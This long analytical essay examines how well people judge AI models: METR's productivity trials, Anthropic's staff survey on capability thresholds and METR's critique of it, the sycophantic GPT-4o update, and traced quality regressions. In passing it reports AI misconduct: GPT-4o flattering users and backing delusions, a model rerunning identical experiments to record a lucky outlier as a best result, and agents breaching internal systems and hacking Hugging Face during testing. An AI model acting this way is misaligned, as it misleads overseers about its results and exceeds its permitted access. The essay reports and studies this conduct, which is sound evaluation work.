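AI models have become better at recognising machine writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simple prompt and no web access. Its team includes all three researchers from the 2025 study and an employee of Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest Pangram each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Among 9,687 human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, accuracy in judging who had written the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

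Experts also cost far more than a model. Russell and colleagues paid about $2.82 per judgement, so a vote by five experts cost about $14 an article. GPT-6.1 Sol now judges a document for less than three cents. Russell's experts read prose by 2024 models, so their scores don't show how well similar experts would do on current models. But a company that only wants to know whether a machine wrote a text has little reason to hire a panel.

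Desai and colleagues also show that recognition can depend heavily on exposure, even for software. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. It also attributed almost everything by Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, to Claude. Similarly, a tester who has just received a new version has a good idea of the model family's style but no labelled examples from that version.

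The style of machine writing has changed since 2024, and so have the cues that identify it. Russell's experts looked for overused words and cheerful, vague conclusions. The models in the 2026 study picked out GPT's hedged claims and its tendency to point out gaps in the evidence, and Claude's dry wit and quiet endings.

### From recognising prose to judging a model

A tester who reports that a candidate version sounds more formulaic than the last one is using much the same skill as Russell's experts. The experts could also describe the features they had noticed, and engineers can count many of those across thousands of replies. But comparing two versions of one model is harder than telling a model's writing from a journalist's.

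The experiments were also easier than most real uses in one respect, because machines wrote half of the articles. If machines had written only 5%, about 42% of the accusations made by an individual expert with the average scores from the last four batches would have been correct.

Russell and colleagues did not investigate the articles' factual accuracy, since it didn't seem to be an important cue for their readers. Expert 4, who identified every o1-pro article as machine-written, might not have known which of them contained mistakes.

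Testing a model differs from recognising machine writing mainly because an article is complete on the page, while much of a model's behaviour appears only when someone compares conversations. To check whether a model flatters people, a tester might ask it to assess the same business plan for an enthusiastic owner and for a sceptical investor. Both replies could be warm, well written and clearly by the same model. The flattery would lie in the difference between them, so a reader who saw only one could miss it, however well they knew the model's style.

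## Judging productivity, capability and risk from experience

A model's effect on someone's work is also the difference between how long a job took with the model and how long it would have taken without it. The person doing the job observes only one of these times. AI companies still ask experienced users how much faster a model makes them and which jobs it could take over. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, relied mainly on such answers to decide whether a new model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

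### Sixteen developers and their own time records

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this kind of impression in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

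The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut the time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accuracy. These groups predicted even larger savings than the developers had, of 39% and 38% respectively.

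The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task, and these measured times contradicted their impression. Becker and colleagues also saw no clear learning effect over a developer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, so their expertise was fractionated even within a single forecast. Their forecasts of task times correlated 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion doesn't change the correlation, so a developer could rank the tasks well and still misjudge AI's effect on all of them.

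The slowdown depended on the setting. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later tools. It is now out of date as a measurement of what AI can do for programmers, but it is more useful as evidence about self-assessment. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and even the lower end is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

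### The follow-up, and what its minus sign means

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many programmers had started to use agents, AI tools that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers and −4% for the new ones.

Read literally, a negative speedup is a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the follow-up as leaving the original estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently because its authors took −18% for a slowdown much like the earlier 19%. METR meant the opposite. The 2025 paper defines its measure as

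S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's follow-up uses the same convention. It gives the old slowdown an interval from +2% to +39%, and it introduces the new figures as some evidence that AI now saves time. With the signs made consistent, the estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
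|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts, 2025 trial | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR has little trust in the figures. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once,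 or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR believes that these problems hide some of the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which AI helps most. That argument partly depends on developers' expectations, which the first trial had shown to be badly wrong. But holding back a task requires only a rough idea of where AI helps more than usual. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Even if that estimate was off by a factor of three, the task would still take much longer if the coin flip ruled out using AI. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

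The experiment also shows that a tool's improvement can become harder to measure as the tool gets better. Fewer people agree to work without it, and their work without it is the only baseline for measuring the improvement.

### Speed, value and METR's own staff

As experiments became harder to run, METR tried a more careful survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers about their gains from AI. The survey, published in May, separates speed from value. Respondents estimated how long the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value).

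Gains in speed and gains in value can differ widely because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them much faster. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long without AI, a speed calculation gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, or nearly four times the old pace. But the person would never have built the website by hand, and it may be worth very little to their employer.

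As METR expected, the median answer was higher for speed, at 3 times, than for value, where three differently worded questions produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Two of these questions, one asking for a fraction and the other for a length of time, were meant to yield nearly the same figure, but the answers differed noticeably. Many respondents probably worked out an answer on the spot, and the wording affected it.

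On one of the value questions, respondents' median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR points out that 1.3 is close to what the developers in its trial believed at about that time. But both figures are beliefs, and the developers' belief was wrong. Workers in other settings may have gained that much in early 2025, but the match doesn't show that they did.

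METR checked the largest claims, which came from seven people who had put their gain in value at 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more accounts because they did not fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth person's agents did seem to be producing a great deal, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than as greater value. The other two people had given too little detail to judge. Only the first two checks involved finished work, and METR's other judgments compared its own impressions with those of the respondents.

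METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, though nobody measured whether their lower figures were more accurate. METR offers four possible reasons for the smaller gains. The staff may have known about the gap found in 2025 and corrected for it, or overcorrected. They may do work that AI helps with less, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first reason. None of the four requires the staff to be better at noticing how much AI helps them. A person who has read that people overestimate AI's help by about 40 percentage points can lower their first estimate, much as a forecaster uses a base rate.

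These findings may not hold for technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views of it. METR still thinks surveys are worth running because they are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't.

### A safety judgement based on 16 employees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards when the company's models reach certain capability thresholds. One threshold in force at the start of 2026 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that a model that can do AI research could speed up AI development so much that existing safety checks no longer keep pace.

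Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models fell short. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February, explains that this no longer worked because the model had passed the limits on most of the tests. On a task of making code run faster, for example, it reached a 427-fold improvement with an experimental set-up. The company estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold improvement. Anthropic therefore based its determination primarily on a survey in which it asked 16 technical employees whether improvements to the software and tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

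At first, 11 of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

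Anthropic argued that watching how a model affects real research could be more accurate than another fixed set of tasks. It wanted respondents from ordinary research and maintenance roles as well as the heaviest users, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of a model cannot have an informed opinion of it. Respondents made specific criticisms, writing that the model had plenty of raw power but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Separately, the company found many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

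Anthropic did not treat the survey as decisive either. The system card calls the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and says the model was in a gray zone. Anthropic therefore prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month, which covers all the company's models, shows less of this caution. Its summary of the survey states that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and leaves out the five people who had first answered otherwise. The report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. That conclusion concerns a higher bar than the survey question, because automating all of the company's research would take much more than replacing one junior employee.

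### METR's objections to the survey

METR reviewed this part of the risk report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, one on the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't, and nothing was redacted.

The most serious objection is that the scale was too coarse at the low end. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million. Even if every respondent were perfectly calibrated, 16 such answers could not distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one. METR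 recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or allowing a write-in percentage.

METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards answering "unlikely". The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level, and the opening line described the survey as a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this as a minor issue.

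METR gave the same rating to the follow-up conversations. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this had happened, but it saw only summaries. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something different, but METR considered it a significant problem that the original report had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

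Questioning only one side can bias the count even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose that one in five respondents, if asked again, would have second thoughts and cross the 50% line. If Anthropic had questioned all 16, about two of the 11 would have moved up and one of the five down, raising the number above the line from five to about six. Questioning only the five can lower the number but never raise it. Too many of the five moved for second thoughts to explain the change, and misunderstanding is more likely. But if as many as five people imagined an easier threshold than the company intended, some of the 11 may have imagined a harder one, and Anthropic reports no follow-up with them.

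METR based its objection about calibration on its own trials, in which developers had misjudged AI's effect on their work. It doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, and was especially sceptical that they could foresee the most anyone could get out of a model they had not used for long.

The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff shared that tendency, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, which would make their "unlikely" more reassuring. But the developers were judging their own past use of a tool, whereas the employees had to imagine the model with better tools that nobody had yet built, and it is easy to underestimate something one has not seen. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust the employees' figures, but it doesn't show which way to correct them.

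Another objection is that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully replaces researchers, so even a perfect survey that ruled out full replacement would not rule out a large speed-up. For example, AI could write all the code and run and analyse all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of research. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Public use provided a form of outcome feedback, but only after Anthropic had made its decision.

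### How later reports used staff impressions

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of further work. The company did not follow up this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before.

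Before any follow-up, five of 16 employees leaned towards seeing Opus 4.6 as a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and five of 18 did for a later model that Anthropic described as a striking leap beyond it. With so few respondents, a real increase could easily have gone unnoticed. People may also have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher as they got used to better models.

The survey now mattered less to the argument. A revised policy had set the threshold at the ability to replace the company's whole research staff or to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below that threshold mainly because employees had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones. The system card calls this a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy,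 who formed it by talking to employees and watching research in progress. It acknowledges that the basis of the judgement is "inherently difficult" to make clear to others, and that the company was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The neonatal nurses showed that a judgement can be sound even when it is hard to explain. Like the nurses' interviewers, Anthropic examined particular incidents, and it published cases in which the model had failed. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. A test, run only when the user asked for one, showed that the API does accept them. In another case, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

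These cases let outsiders see what the employees had noticed. But they come from internal reports of problems, so they cannot show how often the model succeeds, and no junior researcher attempted the same work for comparison. The officer's judgement also could not be checked against anything like the blood tests available for the nurses' cues.

Staff estimates of productivity have meanwhile grown. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported in June that the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers put their output at about four times what it would otherwise be. The company's engineers were also producing far more code: from April to June, a typical engineer's daily total of merged code was eight times its 2024 level. The amount of code is easy to count, but it doesn't measure value or speed on a fixed task. In the Mythos Preview system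 card, Anthropic also expects that doubling the rate of AI progress would take far more than a doubling of individual productivity.

By August Anthropic had a test with known answers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that month's report, describes CoBench, which uses technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved and measures how often a model finds the cause. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic had filtered out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which biases the comparison against the older model. The company thought a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. That threshold is itself a judgement, but people can debate it in advance, and each diagnosis is either right or wrong.

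According to Mowshowitz, many engineers were by then saying that models might fully replace junior employees within several months. He thought the reported failures were no worse than those expected of a junior employee. Anthropic still judged that its models could not replace its whole research staff and had not yet doubled the pace of progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was nonetheless seeing signs of acceleration.

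### Why experience helped so little

Developers who forecast how long a task will take can check the forecast when the task ends. They can't check a forecast of the time AI will save on it, because they can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Averaging over many tasks could provide an estimate, but the 2025 trial shows how many that takes. With 246 tasks, its interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. A single developer did about a sixteenth as many tasks, so their interval would have been about four times as wide, from roughly 36% less time to more than twice as long. Even a complete record of a developer's own work was therefore compatible with the saving they believed in.

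If the trial's interval is the usual 95% confidence interval, a developer would need around 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% saving. At two hours each, that is about 12 weeks of full-time work, half of it without AI. A new model would probably come out before the end, and the developer might quit early.

Without an answer, people may rely on whatever is easiest to notice. Screen recordings from the trial show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort. If they judged time by effort, that would be another case of attribute substitution, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence on effort unclear.

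Some downsides also fall outside a user's view. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still gaining, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than the gains. A developer who correctly notices that they finished early can still be wrong about whether the team saved time. The pace of a whole company's research is even harder for one employee to observe.

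These problems are worse when people have had little time with the model. Anthropic noted that some respondents' experience behind the Opus 4.6 survey was with earlier versions of the model, and METR asked the company to state in future what access respondents had and for how long. Respondents' estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times their former output. Part of that range must reflect different jobs, since AI helps more with some tasks than others. Nobody can say how much of it reflects error, because there was no measured gain to compare the estimates with.

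The survey question at least had a deadline. In principle, someone could have checked in May 2026 whether Opus 4.6 with better tools could do a junior researcher's job, and scored all 16 forecasts. But Anthropic had made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, so probably nobody spent the three months trying to get the most out of the older model. By April the company was asking about the new one. When models change this quickly, people can move on from a model before forecasts about it come due.

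METR would like to survey the same people repeatedly and compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. That would show whose forecasts differed from their later impressions, but not whether those impressions were correct. Someone who predicted a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027 and then felt 2.5 times as productive would appear accurate even if the real gain was different.

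## Impressions of changed models that were later checked

When people say that a model has changed, the company that runs it can check that impression by looking up what its engineers altered and when. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this after complaints and published their findings. In the best-known case, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update before its release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

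OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

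The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The launch process had no test for it. The testers' subjective remarks were the only grounds for withholding the update, and OpenAI chose to launch it.

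According to VentureBeat (2025), users soon noticed that ChatGPT uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI adds that the chatbot fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

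In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons not to launch. If necessary, it would block a launch based on "qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, let volunteers try some versions early and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

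### What the testers had noticed

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. There is a good argument for this view, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, which can favour flattery, and its A/B tests look at the same ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says more generally that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them. The A/B test was therefore hardly an independent check for flattery. The testers could instead compare the replies with what they knew of the company's standards. Flattery is also likely to show first in a model's tone, which is what bothered some of them, and like the neonatal nurses, they may have noticed a problem before they could describe it.

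But the nurses suspected a particular illness that a blood test could confirm, whereas "slightly off" is too vague to predict a specific fault. People could have applied the same remark to an update that was cold, long-winded or careless with facts. The testers also had a name for sycophancy and a reason to look for it, but they worried about something else. OpenAI wrote its account after it knew how the launch had gone, when it was easy to pick out the comments that fitted. In that account, OpenAI quotes one word from the testers, "felt". Nobody has published how often the testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine.

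The testers probably did notice something real, because a shift towards flattery is a shift in tone. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that experts can tell when a model's manner has changed, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when the change is harmful. Interviews like those with the nurses, in which testers went back over the replies that had bothered them, might have shown how close they came to recognising the fault.

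### How much an objection should count

How much a company should worry about an objection depends on how often its testers object to sound updates. Bayes' rule shows how. Let d be the share of updates that are defective, s the share of defective updates to which testers object, and q the share of sound updates to which they object. The chance that an update is defective, given an objection, is

p = d·s / (d·s + (1 − d)·q)

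Suppose that 10% of updates are defective and that testers object to 60% of those. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 updates at two false-alarm rates. All the numbers are invented.

| | Testers object to 30% of sound updates | Testers object to 10% of sound updates |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to defective updates | 60 | 60 |
| Objections to sound updates | 270 | 90 |
| Chance of a defect after an objection | 18% | 40% |
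| Chance of a defect without an objection | 6% | 5% |

The testers catch the same 60 defective updates in both cases, but the rate of false alarms matters to the company's decisions. With an 18% chance of a defect, withholding the update makes sense if releasing a defective one would do more than about 4.5 times as much damage as delaying a sound one. That threshold falls to 1.5 times when the chance is 40%. An objection that is probably mistaken can still justify a delay if a defect could do serious harm and the delay would do little.

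The number of testers who object matters too, and OpenAI says only that "some expert testers" felt the model was off. If ten testers each independently object to 60% of defective updates and 10% of sound ones, at least one will object to 65% of the sound updates. At least one objection therefore raises the chance of a defect only from 10% to 15%, while at least three raise it to 61%. Real testers talk to each other and try the same model, so their mistakes would not be fully independent, and three objections would usually be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

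A company can also respond to an objection by investigating further. Suppose testers' objections imply an 18% chance that an update is defective. If a second test that catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound updates also flags this one, the chance rises to 78%, provided the test's errors are independent of the testers' errors. But engineers have to know what to test for. In April 2025, the comment "slightly off" gave them little indication of what to test, whereas "it agrees with everything I say" would have pointed them to a suitable test.

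### OpenAI's promise since then

OpenAI has slowed work on a model since making its promise, but for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra, its latest model, over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's agents had breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators could reconstruct these events, and nobody needed a tester's intuition to know they were serious.

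The Astra case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would block a launch because a model felt wrong. Outsiders might never learn of such a decision, since a company can retrain a doubtful version before they know it exists. And because that version would be withheld, public use couldn't show whether the testers had been right.

### Faults that users noticed first

The GPT-4o testers at least knew they were trying a new version. Users who complain that a model has got worse often don't know whether anything has changed, and at first the company may not know either.

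In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that this initially looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually traced it to faults in the systems that run its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

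Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says the first fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and had worse effects from 29 August. Another lasted from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes and published a technical explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

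Most requests were unaffected at any one time, though InfoQ reports that the affected share for Claude Sonnet 4 reached 16% in the worst hour. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, reports that about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Two users could therefore disagree about whether Claude had got worse even if both were right about the answers they had received.

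Something similar happened the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users who saw very different problems depending on when they worked and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the differences to three unrelated changes the company had made, each of which affected different users at different times.

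| Change | In force | Effect | Why Anthropic missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent | Internal tests had shown only a slight loss, which the company accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | The bug needed an idle session, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
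| An instruction to keep messages between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. Finding the cause of the deletion bug took more than a week. The bug had already passed human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff.

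Ordinary variation hides a real decline because it makes even an unchanged model look worse to some users. Suppose a model fails on 20% of tasks and 100,000 people each give it ten tasks a day. If the failures are random, about 3,300 of those people will see it fail on at least half their tasks on any given day. Some of them will post about it, find others who had the same experience and reasonably suspect a common cause.

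Anthropic tested the third change by removing lines from the instructions one by one and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 80% of tasks solved to 77%, a user would need about 2,300 tasks under each set of instructions to detect it reliably from the success rate. Nobody completed that many by hand in four days. Anyone who correctly sensed this change must have seen a larger effect in their own work or reacted to something easier to see, such as the shorter messages.

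A rare fault can be much easier to recognise. OpenAI found a bug in Codex, its programming agent, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a tester who ran 100 sessions would have had at most a 22% chance of seeing it. But a tester who did see an English answer suddenly continue in Korean, for example, could recognise the fault without statistics.

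Many Anthropic employees were also using versions of Claude Code built for trying out new features, which differed slightly from what customers had. The company now wants more employees to use the exact public version. OpenAI made a similar change during a 2025 investigation of Codex, moving all its employees to the same set-up as its customers. Even skilled staff at either company could not notice a fault that was absent from the version they used.

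### Noticing a change and explaining it

Users can be right that a product has got worse without knowing why. Many of those who complained in spring 2026 talked about Claude itself, but all three faults were in the software around the models. The faults did not affect programs that used the same models through Anthropic's API.

Some users also accused the company of hiding changes from them. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had responded to complaints by saying that the company had lowered the default effort. It had done so after users said Claude used too many tokens, the units of text that count towards a subscriber's limits. His explanation was true but incomplete, because the deletion bug had also been active for about two weeks. After Anthropic confirmed the faults, Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier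 replies.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. It gave a similar assurance in 2025, when it denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The 2026 case is less clear-cut because Anthropic deliberately chose the lower effort setting, knew it would slightly reduce the model's intelligence, and told users in a notice inside the product. People who suspected that the decline resulted from a decision were therefore partly right.

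The Codex investigation of October 2025 shows that the same complaints can have many possible explanations. Reports of worse performance had been growing since around the launch of a new Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI's staff saw no immediate sign of a problem in their own use or in the main product figures, but they assigned a team to investigate full time for a week. They also sorted through more than 100 reports a day and improved the fault-reporting tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

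In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025), the nickname of Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux, reports that the team found several small faults, including the language-switching bug and some older hardware that performed slightly worse, but no single large one. The way people were using Codex also contributed. When a conversation gets too long, the program replaces it with a summary and continues. More sessions were reaching that point, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Users had also been connecting more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler set-ups.

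Complaints about speed were also partly right. OpenAI's measurements showed that Codex had been responding faster over time, but in a few of the reported sessions the model kept retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. A whole job could therefore take longer even though the responses came faster. The team ruled out other possible causes, such as recent changes to the prompts and the use of web search.

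Finding a fault doesn't prove that it caused the complaints. Engineers who spend a week searching a complicated system will probably find something wrong, whether or not anyone has complained. The language bug is a convincing explanation because it matches an unusual symptom exactly. Slightly weaker hardware could explain almost any complaint, so it is harder to confirm as the cause of a particular one.

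More recent complaints also had mixed causes. Sina's news report *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) summarises three repairs that Sottiaux announced after users of Astra reported poor quality in September 2026. Some servers had the wrong settings and produced measurably worse results. An optional experiment, which affected an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or answer an old message. And some "skills", sets of instructions that people had written for earlier models, were triggered too often or kept Astra from checking its work. A user could easily have blamed the model for this last problem, which came from instructions that had helped an older one.

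### Complaints without a confirmed cause

An investigation can also miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the Codex user johnzfitch, describes one that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. It came from a security measure that ran each time the program started. The user reported the fault on 8 January 2026, with its cause and some measurements, and work on a fix reached OpenAI's code the next day. By this account, the fault had lasted more than three months. It can't explain the complaints from September, and nobody has shown how many of the later ones it explains.

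In May 2026, users said GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex. Sottiaux replied on 15 May that the team was investigating but had nothing conclusive, and that its systems were healthy. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when the answer was that a user had "got used to the current level of magic" and wanted more. This plausibly explains some complaints, because people tend to give a model harder work as they learn what it can do, so it may fail more often even if it hasn't changed.

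That explanation may not have been right this time. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux wrote the next morning that the team had found and fixed two issues that "could explain" the decline. AI Scroll is a minor website, and "could explain" doesn't establish that those issues were responsible. Still, the update came less than a day after a report that the systems were healthy, so users who are told that nothing is wrong have some reason to keep an open mind.

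Complaints continued in June, when a programmer posted *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* on OpenAI's forum. The post describes a model that no longer followed instructions and whose reported fixes didn't work. The programmer believed that neither the code nor their own way of working had changed, but admitted that the judgement was subjective and that they had no solid evidence. The cause might have been a new fault, an unlucky week or a project that had gradually become harder.

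Published investigations may make users look more reliable than they are. A company has more to write about when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing, and it never investigates most complaints. These cases show that users sometimes notice real faults before the company does, but not how often a wave of complaints results from a real fault. The companies also investigated themselves, and outsiders could check little of what they reported.

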